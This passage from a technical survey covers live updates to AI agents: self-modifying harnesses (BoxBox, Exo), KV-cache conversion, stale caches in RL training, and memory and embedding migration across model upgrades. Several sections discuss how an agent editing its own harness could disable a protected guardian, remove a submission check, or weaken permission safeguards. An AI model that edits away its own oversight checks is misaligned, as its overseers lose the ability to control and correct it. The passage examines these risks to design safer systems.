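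The method can catch some mistakes that a round trip misses, because it checks what the new version does with the converted data. But while the old version leads, the new version is judged by whether it matches the old one's behaviour, and the new features go untested. After the swap, the versions diverge the first time a client sends `PUT-number`, since the old one can't carry it out. Mvedsua then stops the old version, so it can no longer switch straight back. For the invoice ledger, Mvedsua would have the same bias towards old behaviour as backward compatibility. It would roll back a correctly converted ledger as soon as a client asked for the total, unless someone had declared the difference.

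### Trying the same methods on an agent

All these experiments need repeatable runs. Hayden and colleagues reran a test whenever its early steps didn't match the recorded ones, and excluded a few stretches of code that never behaved consistently. *Sinatra* (Rumsevicius, Venkateshwaran and colleagues, 2023) updates a web browser by replaying its recorded unpredictable events in the new version. An agent is even less predictable, because a language model's output is usually partly random. A harness could remove this randomness from the comparison by recording the model's responses and giving the same ones to the old and new ledgers, with a rule that adds the currency to each old-style call.

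Replay stops working once the new version does something that has no record. Suppose the harness runs two copies of the whole agent, one with each scorer, and only the leader can make real payments. If the follower decides to pay invoice 130 next while the leader pays 122, the harness has no bank response to give the follower. Mvedsua would then stop the follower, even if its order was better.

A server test also has a clear result, because the file either arrives or it doesn't. It is harder to define failure when the old scorer returns 0.85 and the new one returns 0.6. A rewrite rule must allow some difference in score, or it would reject every scorer that had learned anything, but if it allows any difference, it will accept every scorer. Even a limit of 0.1 would allow a drop from 0.85 to 0.78, which crosses the 0.8 threshold and stops a payment. The scorer swap is similar in interface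 to the seven server updates that hardly ever failed, but those updates changed at most 76 functions each, whereas a new scorer can change every score.

Even when success on the whole task is clear, such as whether the agent paid all 200 invoices correctly, testing takes many runs because the outcome varies by chance. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time without an update and 85% with one, testers need nearly 700 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, whereas a deterministic server needs one run per update point. The shortcut that eliminated most of the server tests would also help less. If an update changes a tool description that the model reads before every response, then every response depends on the update, and updating just before a response is no longer equivalent to updating just after it.

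The best result in the timing study relied on updating at the top of a server's loop, where no request is half-finished. An agent's harness also has a loop: it calls the model, runs the tool the model selects, and adds the result to the context. But the top of that loop can fall between recording invoice 121 and marking it as paid. A state filter like those in PROTEOS would suit the agent better. The harness could wait to update until the ledger contained no recorded but unpaid invoices, a condition it can check without interpreting the model's output. But if the agent records all 200 invoices before paying any, the condition won't hold again until the last payment.

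## Experiments in which an agent reloads its own software during a task

In the server experiments, people wrote the patches and decided when it was safe to apply them. In *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent does both. The system, BoxBox, lets a coding agent revise its own harness partway through a task and continue under the new version with the same conversation, terminal and project files. Updates replace ordinary code and written instructions but leave the language model's weights unchanged.

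### One update, step by step

An update begins when the agent calls a tool named `boxbox()`. The call requests a review and doesn't have to propose a change. A separate program called the kernel then suspends the loop in which the model acts on the task, though any build or test already running in the terminal continues. Under the initial harness, the agent must do some work and wait 30 minutes after a review before requesting another.

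The `boxbox()` call is the update point. It falls between the model's ordinary actions, so the harness isn't partway through another tool call. This is a weaker condition than quiescence, because the kernel doesn't check whether any larger piece of work is complete. The invoice agent could call `boxbox()` after recording invoice 121 and before marking it as paid, and the kernel would still proceed. But the weaker condition avoids the deadlock described earlier between a task and the swap it is waiting for.

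Next, the kernel saves the context by having the running harness export a snapshot of the conversation, the review history and a record of which events earlier reviews covered. The terminal session and the project files stay where they are and need no conversion, but the new harness must still be able to work with them. For instance, the harness detects that a command has finished when a marker appears in the terminal. If an update changed the marker during a long build, the new harness could wait for the new marker, which the old command will never print.

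The kernel then starts a review session, a separate conversation with the same model under the current harness. The reviewer reads the task record and the history of earlier revisions, and treats the project's code as read-only. It can edit the harness and commit the changes, or leave the harness alone. In a run on FluidSynth, a music synthesizer, the reviewer first found that the agent was using model calls just to wait for slow commands. It made no change, because the harness already had a way to wait. When this happened again, the reviewer lengthened the wait inside the existing command tool in the second review. A single call could then complete a build, five test renders and a check of the output.

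If the reviewer has committed a change, the kernel loads the candidate and runs an interface check, which tests whether the candidate can run a task and accept transferred context. For the state transfer, the kernel gives the candidate a copy of the snapshot to import and keeps the original in case the import fails. The old harness holds the terminal until the import succeeds. The kernel then passes the terminal to the new version and lets the agent resume. Giuffrida and Tanenbaum's framework for C programs used a similar order, with the old process waiting until the new one had its data.

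If the import succeeds, the new harness can read the old conversation, but the conversation may still contain plans that assume the old tools. BoxBox partly addresses this problem by letting the reviewer leave a note on how to use the changes and continue the task. The harness prompts the resumed agent to read the note.

The new version stays provisional until the agent reaches its next requested review without a runtime fault. If a fault occurs before then, the kernel restores the last confirmed harness and its saved state, and starts a review of the failure. Mvedsua also kept the old version of a server available after an update, but it ran both versions and compared their output. BoxBox only stores the old harness, so the kernel won't detect a change in behaviour that causes no fault.

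Rollback is also incomplete. Recovery from a fault opens a new terminal, which loses any settings held in the old shell. The project files keep every change made under the faulty version, so the restored conversation may be older than the files. BoxBox keeps its execution records so that the agent can work out what happened in between. If an invoice agent's restored conversation ended at invoice 130 and it had since paid five more, it could pay those five again unless it read the records carefully.

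### Why the kernel stays outside

Tan and colleagues let the agent edit the whole harness but keep the kernel separate from it. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that guards against what it calls fate-sharing. If the agent can edit the code that repairs it, one bad edit can disable both the agent and the repair code. Shi and colleagues, who built the component-reloading framework Cordis, give the same warning.

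In a BoxBox run on Clippy, a tool that checks Rust programs, the terminal's shell exited while the agent was waiting for a long build. The harness had a function for opening a new terminal, but its main loop raised an exception before reaching that function. The review that followed replaced the exception with a call to the function. The revised harness doesn't rerun the interrupted command, because the command may already have changed some files.

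In Exo, a protected component called the guardian, $G$, decides whether a candidate harness $c'$ may replace the current one, $c_t$, given the system's state $s_t$:

$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} c' & \text{if } G(s_t, c') = 1 \\ c_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $G$ accepts only candidates that have a certain property, and the initial harness has it too. Then every later harness has the property when installed, because each step either keeps the current version or installs one that $G$ accepted. This induction relies on $G$ never changing. If the agent could edit $G$, it could install a version that accepts anything, and later harnesses might then lack the property.

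Exo protects the agent's history similarly. The harness can add to the record of messages, tool calls and updates but can't alter or delete earlier entries, so the evidence of a failed update remains after the rollback. Both guarantees hold only if the agent has no other way to reach the protected parts, and Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that Exo's development configuration doesn't enforce this. They add that recovering from a hung harness requires something outside it with the authority to stop it.

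The guarantee also covers only what $G$ tests. By default, Exo's guardian tests whether the candidate builds, which Krentsel and colleagues say "guarantees neither task correctness nor improvement". BoxBox also requires the candidate to import the context. Neither system protects the agent's judgement about what to change. BoxBox runs each review under the current harness, so a bad edit to the reviewing instructions could make every later review worse without causing a fault.

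### Speed gains over four hours

Tan and colleagues tested BoxBox on tasks in which an agent tries to make an open-source project run a fixed workload faster. In one task, the project is a C compiler and the workload is compiling the SQLite database. The agent can submit its work to an automatic judge at any time. The judge runs the project in a separate container, checks the results against hidden test cases and returns the speedup over the original. Incorrect work scores zero, and a run's final score is the best speedup from a correct submission. Time spent on reviews and judging counts towards a four-hour limit.

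In the comparison, each method had three four-hour runs on each of 50 test tasks. Every method used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and began with the same simple harness, which runs terminal commands and shows the model their output.

| Method | When the harness changes | Speedup | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged harness | Never | 1.44 | $23.22 |
| Offline revision | Beforehand, using other tasks | 1.28 | $24.56 |
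| Revision between attempts | After each attempt at the same task | 1.54 | $12.98 |
| BoxBox | During the task, at the agent's request | 1.70 | $16.43 |

The gap widened as the runs went on. In the last two hours, BoxBox rose from 1.53 to 1.70, while the unchanged harness rose from 1.41 to 1.44. A typical run had five reviews, which used a median of 2.1% of the time and 13.8% of the model cost.

Of the methods compared here, revision between attempts is the most like an ordinary restart. After each attempt, an outside controller revises the harness and starts a new session, which keeps the project's code but discards the conversation. The agent may then repeat experiments because it no longer has the results. Preserved context may explain only part of the gain from 1.54 to 1.70, however, because the two methods also differ in who decides when to revise. Restarting also had an advantage, since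 shorter conversations take less compute to process.

The work on the C compiler illustrates how a harness revision can help with a task. In its first review, the agent added a helper for repeated timing runs. Later, a change to the compiler seemed to cut compilation time by 9.4%, but when the agent alternated runs of the old and new compilers, their median times were nearly identical. In its third review, the agent built this alternation into the helper, which it then used to reject several other useless changes before it found two that worked.

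Tan and colleagues also tried two restricted versions of BoxBox on 14 of the test tasks. Scheduling a review every 30 minutes, instead of letting the agent choose when to review, lowered the speedup from 1.58 to 1.51. Limiting what the agent could edit lowered it to 1.35. This matters for safety because limiting edits is one of the simplest ways to limit the damage from a bad one. But 14 tasks is a small sample, and narrow editing can work well elsewhere. The version with limited edits followed a method from *Self-Harness* (Hangfan Zhang, Shao Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent makes small changes aimed at particular failures and keeps them only after regression testing. On a set of terminal tasks, that method raised one model's pass rate on held-out cases from 40.5% to 61.9%.

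How much mid-task revision helps also depends on how repetitive the work is. Krentsel and colleagues ran Exo in an online role-playing game against Codex and Pi, two coding agents with ordinary harnesses. When the goal was to train a character's combat skills to the maximum, Exo spent more than the others at first, as it built and revised a combat tool. It made sixteen edits to itself and finished for $3.71, compared with $7.26 for Codex and $7.95 for Pi. But when the goal was to complete as many different quests as possible, Exo cost more than either, because a tool built for one quest was of little use in the next.

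### A check that blocked 473 submissions

Offline revision left the agent slower than no revision. It used 45-minute runs on 40 training tasks, and the resulting harness did not transfer well to the longer test runs. Tan and colleagues traced one failure in detail.

During training, agents had reported speedups for code that hadn't changed, or kept timings without noting which version of the code they came from, so the revision process added a check to the harness. Before submitting, the agent had to write a file that identified the old and new versions, gave at least three timings of each and included evidence of correctness. The improvement also had to exceed both 5% of the original running time and twice the measured noise. If anything was missing, the harness blocked the submission and showed the agent what to repair.

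On one test task, the agent kept its versions and evidence inside the project's repository, but the check ran in the parent directory. The check couldn't find the new version there, so it blocked the submission before examining any timings. The agent kept repairing the evidence, which didn't change where the check searched. The harness blocked 473 submission requests over 3 hours and 46 minutes of a four-hour run.

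This harness loaded correctly, ran without crashing and returned well-formed error messages. BoxBox's checks on loading and importing would probably have accepted it too. An agent using BoxBox could have asked for a review and removed the check, whereas the offline method did not allow the harness to change during the test. But BoxBox confirms any version that reaches the next requested review without a fault, so asking for the review would have confirmed this harness. If the repair had then failed, the kernel would have restored the version that blocked submissions.

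*Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) presents a harness with stricter checks before loading. Agents write rules for their own execution, such as when to condense a long conversation, and a verifier proves that each rule meets stated requirements before it loads. Such a proof could have ruled out the 473 blocked submissions, but only if someone had defined a valid submission and required the harness to let every one through. Replaying recorded cases doesn't need a complete set of requirements, and it can catch harmful side effects. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), replay rejected 383 changes, 211 of which had improved the failure they were meant to fix but made protected behaviour worse.

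The BoxBox results don't include enough information to work out how often its own checks failed or succeeded. Tan and colleagues classify 620 updates that took effect, but they don't report how many candidates failed to load, how many imports failed or how often the kernel restored an old version. They also count reviews that agents requested together with reviews that followed a fault. The PROTEOS study did report its failed updates.

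The study measured speed and cost but not safety. If an agent had removed a permission check from its harness, its score could have stayed the same or risen. Tan and colleagues warn that revisions may weaken existing safeguards, and that the kernel's validation and rollback are not a complete security boundary. They ran the experiments in isolated environments. They call for production use to include further sandboxing, access control and monitoring, with human oversight of each change before it takes effect.

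### Adding a part instead of replacing one

Some agents only add components while they run, which avoids several of these difficulties. *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari, 2026) describes a system that writes a new Python function when a user asks for something it can't do. A language model turns the request into a short specification, writes tests from it, and then writes the function. If the function passes, the model writes more tests based on the finished code. If the function fails either set of tests, the model tries again, up to a limit of six attempts. Once the function passes both sets, SelfEvolve loads it with Python's `importlib.reload()` and uses it to answer the request without restarting.

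The reload command would be riskier for replacing a function than for adding one. It runs a module's code again, but other parts of the program that have already imported a function from that module by name keep the old version. A new function avoids this problem because nothing has imported it yet.

Fahim and colleagues ran SelfEvolve five times on each of eleven tasks and judged the results with human-written tests. It passed 51 of the 55 runs. Without the early tests and the feedback from them, it passed 40. Because the same model writes both the functions and SelfEvolve's own tests, the same misreading of a request could appear in both, and a wrong function would then pass those tests. The experiment also provides little evidence about side effects on the rest of a program, because the tasks were independent of each other. Fahim and colleagues left regression testing of connected functions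 to future work.

In *AEROS* (2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues loaded new skills into a simulated robot arm. The robot started with a module for making dumplings. After it finished that task, the system added a module for cleaning a table, and the robot had to plan and carry out the cleaning with its new skills. Both the loading and the cleaning succeeded in all 100 trials, but Qin and colleagues note that the perfect loading rate is "by construction", because the module registry accepts any well-formed definition. The update took less than a microsecond because it only added an entry to the registry.

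The later cleaning task is the more informative part of the test, because it required the planner to find and use the new skills. Even so, the planner followed fixed rules, no task was in progress during the update, and the dumpling module stayed in place. The trials therefore didn't test moving a half-finished task from an old module to a new one. AEROS also has no equivalent of BoxBox's kernel for recovering from a failed agent, so the whole system stops if the agent crashes. Qin and colleagues suggest saving the agent's state each time it makes a new plan, and adding a small separate program that restarts the agent from that state when it stops responding.

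## Experiments on carrying state across a change of model

BoxBox could pass a saved conversation to each new harness because the language model that read it stayed the same. When the weights change too, the state to carry over also includes arrays of numbers computed with the old weights, which may not work correctly with the new ones.

Suppose a small network processes a supplier's invoices one after another and carries two numbers from each invoice to the next. In the old network, the first number rises with the amount owed and the second with how late the payment is. A new network, trained from a different random start, works equally well but uses the first number for lateness and the second for the amount. If the harness copies the state $(0.9, 0.1)$ across, a large debt that is nearly on time becomes a small debt that is very late. Both networks take two numbers between 0 and 1, so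 the copy passes every interface check.

The thermostat that confused Fahrenheit with Celsius failed in a similar way, but a programmer who knew the units could write the conversion. Here the right conversion is to swap the two numbers, but only someone who knew what each one stood for could know that. A real network keeps thousands of numbers to which nobody assigned meanings, and the numbers in two trained networks seldom correspond one to one.

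### Converting a KV cache exactly

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of blocks. In each block, every token has a vector $u$, from which the block computes a key $k = W_K u$ and a value $v = W_V u$. When the model generates a new token, the block computes a query $q$ and compares it with every earlier key using the product $q \cdot k$. It then averages the earlier values, giving more weight to tokens with higher products. The KV cache stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. If the weights change but the cache is kept, the block compares queries computed with the new weights to keys computed with the old ones.

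Many systems update a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large matrix $W$ alone and adds a product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + sBA.$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale, and the pair $A$ and $B$ is called an adapter. If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains four million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it contains 32,000.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveLoRA*, use this structure to convert a cache without rereading the text. They allow changes only in the model's last block, and for keys and values they fix $A$ and let only $B$ change. The vector $u$ that enters the last block is then the same under every version. When the model first reads a token, the system saves $\hat{k} = W_K u$ and $z = Au$. For any later version $B'$, the correct key is

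$$k' = \hat{k} + sB'z.$$

(The real system also adds a constant and rotates each key according to the token's position, in the same way for every version.) Values work similarly.

An invented case with two-number vectors shows the correction. Let $s = 1$ and

$$u = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

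The system saves $\hat{k} = (2, 1)$ and $z = 2 + 1 = 3$. The old key is $(2, 1) + 3(0.1, 0) = (2.3, 1)$, and the corrected key is $(2, 1) + 3(0, 0.2) = (2, 1.6)$. Computing the new key from scratch gives the same answer:

$$(W_K + B'A)\,u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a query of $(1, 2)$, the corrected key scores 5.2 and the stale one 4.3. If another token's correct score is 4.8, the stale key makes the model wrongly attend more to that other token.

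Now suppose the update also changes an earlier block, so that the same token reaches the last block as $(2.5, 1)$. Its correct key is $(2.5, 1.7)$, but the formula still gives $(2, 1.6)$ because it uses numbers saved from the old $u$. The system can't work out the new $u$ from the change in weights alone, because the earlier block's output depends on its attention to all the preceding tokens and on further nonlinear steps. It has to run that block again. Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *CacheReforge*, also conclude that correcting the stored values accurately would repeat most of the computation that the cache was meant to avoid. For updates to earlier blocks, Huang and colleagues propose saving the inputs to the first changed block and rerunning the model from there.

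The model has usually already computed scores for the next token before a switch, so a correct cache isn't enough to make the switch safe. LiveLoRA therefore treats the adapter, the cache and the next-token scores as one version. It converts the cache in private and runs the latest token through the last block again to get new scores. Then it takes a lock and checks whether any session has produced another token in the meantime. If one has, the system rejects the prepared update. Otherwise, it replaces all three together. If an error occurs before the switch, the old version stays in place.

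Huang and colleagues prove that the converted model gives the same next-token probabilities as the new model would after processing the whole text from the start, and that this holds for any continuation. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, no hidden state other than the cache, and no changes outside the last block. It also takes the text as given, though the old model may have generated some text that the new model might never have generated.

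In tests on a model with three billion parameters, the converted keys and values exactly matched those from a full reread. The resulting choice of next token also matched when both runs used the same attention code. Leaving the old cache in place changed the model's top choice in 8–17% of comparisons, and in 35% during a stress test of 100 updates. The first version of LiveLoRA computed the new scores with its own attention routine, and the rounding differences this introduced changed the top choice in 2–4% of the ordinary tests, even though the keys and values were identical.

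Conversion took 18 milliseconds for a text of 32,700 tokens, compared with 919 for a full reread. For 32 sessions of about 8,000 tokens each, it took 66 milliseconds instead of 4.5 seconds. But saving the extra numbers slows ordinary text generation by about 5%. LiveLoRA cut total running time by 16% with an update every 32 tokens, and by 4% with one every 128 tokens. Huang and colleagues estimate that it stops saving time overall when updates are more than about 600 tokens apart. An agent that changed its weights once an hour would pause for less time at each update but work more slowly between updates.

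The updates in these tests were random numbers rather than learned values. Nobody has yet shown how much a model can learn when only its last block can change and half of each key and value adapter is fixed.

### Recomputing part of a cache

When an update changes earlier blocks, the harness can still try to avoid a full reread by refreshing only some layers of the cache. Cao and colleagues studied this on two Qwen2.5 models that received repeated LoRA updates. They tested 72 combinations of conditions and counted a cache as safe if, compared with a fresh one, it gave next-token probabilities with a KL divergence of at most 0.05, the same top choice at least 99% of the time, and a task score at most 0.01 lower. The stale cache was safe without any refresh in 37 cases. Refreshing some of the affected layers was enough in 18, and the other 17 required refreshing all of them.

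The analysis behind the method gives a sufficient condition for leaving layers stale. Let $z^{(b)}$ be the model's next-token scores when the cache is fresh below layer $b$ and stale from there up. Refreshing one more layer at a time moves the scores step by step towards their fresh values, and the total length of the steps is

$$T_b = \sum_{\ell = b}^{N-1} \lVert z^{(\ell)} - z^{(\ell+1)} \rVert,$$

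where $N$ is the number of layers. The KL divergence from the fresh model's probabilities is then at most $T_b^2/4$. The top choice can't change if $T_b$ is less than half its lead over the runner-up, because the leader's score can fall by at most $T_b$ and the runner-up's can rise by at most $T_b$. If an agent's model prefers "pay" to "queue" by 3 points, a $T_b$ of 1 is harmless. If the lead is 0.5, the same stale layers could change the decision.

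Calculating $T_b$ requires the fresh cache, so the harness can't use it to decide whether to compute one. CacheReforge instead records which version of the adapter produced each layer's entries. For each layer, it multiplies the distance the adapter has moved since then by a sensitivity measured beforehand, and it refreshes layers up to the last one whose product exceeds a threshold. In tests on 96 new sequences of updates, this recomputed 5.4% of the layers on average and reduced the KL divergence by 92% compared with leaving the cache alone. The resulting cache deliberately mixes versions, and measurements from similar updates don't guarantee that this is safe for an unusual one. More recomputation doesn't always help, because errors from different stale layers can cancel out, and refreshing one layer can remove that cancellation.

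### New weights in the middle of an answer

The most common live updates to language models happen during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a checker scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Some answers take much longer than others. According to *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, the longest can be up to five times the length of the shortest. If every processor waits for the last answer before loading new weights, many sit idle.

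Some systems accept part of that delay. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each generator finishes its current small batch of answers before it loads the new weights. This is close to quiescence, and no answer mixes model versions. Other systems replace the weights while answers are half-written, and then must handle the existing cache.

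In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) keep the existing cache when the model's weights change during training. Generation pauses briefly while the new weights arrive, then the model continues each answer using keys and values computed by earlier versions. On 128 GPUs, this system reached the same scores on mathematics problems about twice as fast as a conventional one. To measure the effect of the stale cache, Piché and colleagues saved the weights after every training step and replayed the process, switching to newer weights at regular intervals within answers of up to 2,048 tokens. At each of three stages of training, the KL divergence from the newest weights working alone was only slightly higher with the stale cache than with a recomputed one. Answers written entirely by old weights diverged more.

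*Magistral* also keeps the old cache and reports that recomputing it was unnecessary, but gives no figures. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that updating the weights immediately and keeping the cache made its training up to four times faster without reducing accuracy. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that can stop an answer after any token, save its cache, and resume from that cache under new weights. *Motif 3* (2026) keeps the cache but discards any answer more than one training step old.

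When new weights arrive, *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) interrupts every unfinished answer, discards the cache, recomputes it from the text so far with the new weights, and continues generating. Even with this extra computation, generation was 12% faster for a small model and 17% faster for a larger one than when the system waited for the longest answer to finish. *KV4-RL* (2026) also recomputes the cache for unfinished answers after each update.

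The error from a stale cache appears to depend heavily on the size of the update. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) measured it after ten training updates, on texts of about 32,000 tokens. Its model has both ordinary attention layers and recurrent layers, which compress everything read so far into a state of fixed size. With both kinds of state stale, the next-token probabilities diverged from the correct ones by 0.0007, about six times the background level from rounding, and each kind contributed roughly half. Huang and colleagues measured a KL divergence dozens of times larger with a stale cache, at 0.027 to 0.038 in their ordinary tests. The models and measures differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning changes the weights in very small steps, while the LiveLoRA tests used random changes. Switching an agent to a newly released model is a far bigger change than either.

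### What the training correction can't do for an agent

Reinforcement learning has another protection that a working agent lacks. The trainer has the probability each token had when the model wrote it, and can compare this with the token's probability under the current weights. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the trainer multiplies the token's influence by $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$. This correction, called importance sampling, reduces the bias that old text introduces into learning. Mistral's report suggests that such corrections may explain why its stale caches did no harm.

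Results from Fu and colleagues show how much can depend on the correction. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on answers from versions up to four steps old. With the standard training formula, it scored 23.3% on a mathematics competition, compared with 42.0% when every answer came from the current version. A formula that accounted separately for the version that generated each answer raised the score to 42.2%. The exact figures are uncertain because they ran each setting once and the drop in score didn't grow steadily with the age of the answers (answers up to eight steps old gave 35.7% under the standard formula). AReaL always recomputes its cache, so stale keys can't explain the drop, but the text was still generated by older weights.

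A deployed agent can't reweight its past actions in this way. If a stale cache leads the invoice agent to pay the wrong supplier, a later correction to the training formula won't recover the money. The success of these systems is therefore good evidence that small weight changes disturb text generation very little, but weaker evidence that an agent can safely ignore the disturbance.

Kapturowski and colleagues (2019) met the same problem earlier with a network that played video games. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent called R2D2 on stored sequences of its past play. The agent's network was recurrent, so it needed a starting state for each sequence, but the saved states had been computed with older weights. They therefore ran the current network over the first part of each sequence to update the state, and trained only on the rest.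 R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games, but that result is for the whole agent, so it doesn't show how much the fresher state helped.

R2D2's warm-up is a partial recomputation, like the one in CacheReforge, but it covers the most recent steps instead of selected layers. It works best when the state depends mainly on recent events. Information about anything important that happened before the warm-up began still has to come from the old state.

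### Notes that one model writes for another

A new model can't use its predecessor's KV cache if the two have different designs, but it can read the same text, so written memory looks like the safest state to carry over. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this with 48 scripted histories and 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model could not know them from training and a program could grade them exactly. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, took turns writing and reading the memory.

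The study compared four kinds of store. The first kept the full transcript, and the second split the transcript into passages and retrieved eight for each question. In the third, the writer condensed the history into notes. In the fourth, it filled in records with a fixed structure, such as "project A, deadline, Friday". Only the notes and records depended on a writer, so only they could get worse when the writer changed.

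| Store | Reader | Accuracy with its own store | Accuracy with the other model's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

If an agent kept its old notes when upgraded from Llama to Qwen, its performance would fall by 13 percentage points. The reverse switch would raise it by 10. The average effect is close to zero, so the planned test for an average loss found none, even though one direction did serious harm.

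The difference came mostly from how much each writer left out. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 65% despite being slightly longer. Goyal and Ray then gave the readers the right note directly, then the original event, to see where accuracy recovered. They attributed 80% of the errors made with notes to the writing stage. Rewriting Llama's notes in Qwen's style didn't help, which suggests that missing facts mattered more than unfamiliar wording.

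The fixed records did much better, but Goyal and Ray designed their structure around the kinds of events in the histories. An agent in real use encounters facts that nobody planned a field for. The ledger in the invoice example also had a fixed structure, and it had no field for currency.

The researchers also tried to repair inherited memory until the new model reached 90% of the accuracy it had with a memory store built for it. Rewriting the notes without the original history never succeeded. With the history, Qwen rebuilt adequate notes in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama rebuilt none because it reached its output limit before finishing. The fixed records reached the target in all 96 cases, at almost no cost.

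Rewriting may have made some notes worse. In the main test, Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, so using Qwen's notes unchanged would have met the target on average. None of Llama's rewrites of those notes met it. In a related test, Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites. An agent that rewrites its notes to suit a new model should keep the old ones until it has compared the two versions.

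### Vectors from two embedding models

Agents with large memories usually search them with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The harness embeds a question and retrieves the records whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

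Training determines how an embedding model's vectors relate to each other, but not which direction represents which meaning. Suppose an old model embeds a note about pounds as $(1, 0)$ and a note about late payment as $(0, 1)$, and a new model does the reverse. Each model works when it embeds both the notes and the queries. If the harness searches the old vectors with the new model's embedding of a query about pounds, $(0, 1)$, the note about pounds scores 0 and the note about late payment scores 1. The search returns the wrong note without raising an error, because both models produce vectors with the same number of components.

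Goyal and Ray measured a milder version of this failure by upgrading the embedding model bge-large-en from version 1.0 to 1.5. Both versions produce vectors of 1,024 numbers. The agents answered 42.6% of questions correctly with only old vectors, 54.5% after every passage was embedded again with the new model, and 47.5% when half the vectors were old and half new. The mixed index therefore lost more than half of the upgrade's benefit. The two versions' vectors were still fairly similar (a cosine of 0.90 in a check), and mixing vectors from unrelated models could give much worse results.

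The straightforward repair is to embed everything again, which restored at least 99% of the target accuracy in all 96 cases at about $0.013 each. Goyal and Ray recommend building the new index separately and switching to it when it is complete. A harness that must change over gradually should keep the two sets of vectors apart and search each with queries embedded by the model that produced it.

Backward-compatible training offers another way, for those who can train the new embedding model themselves. The new model has to perform its own task well and also produce vectors that suit the old arrangement. One method keeps the old model's final classification layer frozen and penalises the new model when that layer misreads its vectors:

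$$L = L_{\text{new}}(\phi'(x)) + \lambda\, L_{\text{old}}(\phi'(x)).$$

Here $\phi'(x)$ is the new model's vector for the input $x$. $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error of the new model's own output layer on that vector, $L_{\text{old}}$ is the frozen layer's error on it, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the two-number example, the frozen layer would treat the new vector for pounds as the one for late payment, so the penalty would make the new model less likely to exchange the directions.

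The aim is for queries embedded by the new model to retrieve old records at least as well as queries embedded by the old model did. The agent can then use the new model immediately and re-embed its old records when convenient. But a large $\lambda$ also preserves the old arrangement's weaknesses, and the old vectors still lack any distinction that the old model failed to capture.

### What the agent has to keep

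Exact conversion is possible only when the saved state contains everything the new weights need. Otherwise, the agent usually has to go back to the input that the old weights used to compute the state, so its options after a change of model depend on what it stored beforehand.

| State | After a change of model | What the agent must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Last-block keys and values, when $A$ and all earlier blocks are fixed | Convert exactly, apart from rounding | $\hat{k}$, $z$ and their counterparts for values |
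| Other keys and values | Recompute, or reuse after a small change that tests have shown to be harmless | The text |
| Recurrent state | Recompute by replaying the input | The whole input, or a recent part for an approximation |
| Embedding vectors | Recompute | The text of each record |
| Notes by the old model | Test with the new model, and rebuild if they fail | The original history |
| Plans and decisions by the old model | Test | Cases with known outcomes |

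A recomputed cache is correct if it matches the keys and values that the new weights produce from the same text. Notes have no equivalent standard, because two models will condense the same history differently, and a faithful rebuild can still omit a fact that the agent needs later. Even with a correct cache, the new model may respond poorly to an instruction that worked with the old one.

Suppose the company replaced the invoice agent's language model after invoice 120. The harness could rebuild the cache by rereading the conversation, and embed the stored records again. To check the notes, it could ask the new model questions about the first 120 invoices and compare the answers with the invoices. Goyal and Ray tried a short check like this, using 20 of their 160 questions to predict accuracy on the other 140. The predictions were off by about 10 percentage points on average, so the check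 could catch a disastrous upgrade but is too coarse to confirm that an upgrade is good.

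## Live updating in deployed systems

Ericsson developed the programming language Erlang for telephone switches, and operators have replaced code in running Erlang systems for decades. An Erlang program consists of many small processes, each with its own memory, that communicate by sending messages. A typical process runs a function that waits for a message, handles it and calls itself with the updated state. Functions are grouped into modules, which the system replaces one at a time.

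According to Erlang/OTP's *Compilation and Code Loading* (OTP is the set of libraries and tools that comes with Erlang), a running system can hold two versions of a module, called current and old. Loading a new version makes the previous one old, but processes that are running the old version carry on. A process moves to the new version when it makes a call that names the module as well as the function:

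```erlang
loop() ->
    receive
        code_switch -> m:loop();
        Msg         -> handle(Msg), loop()
    end.
```

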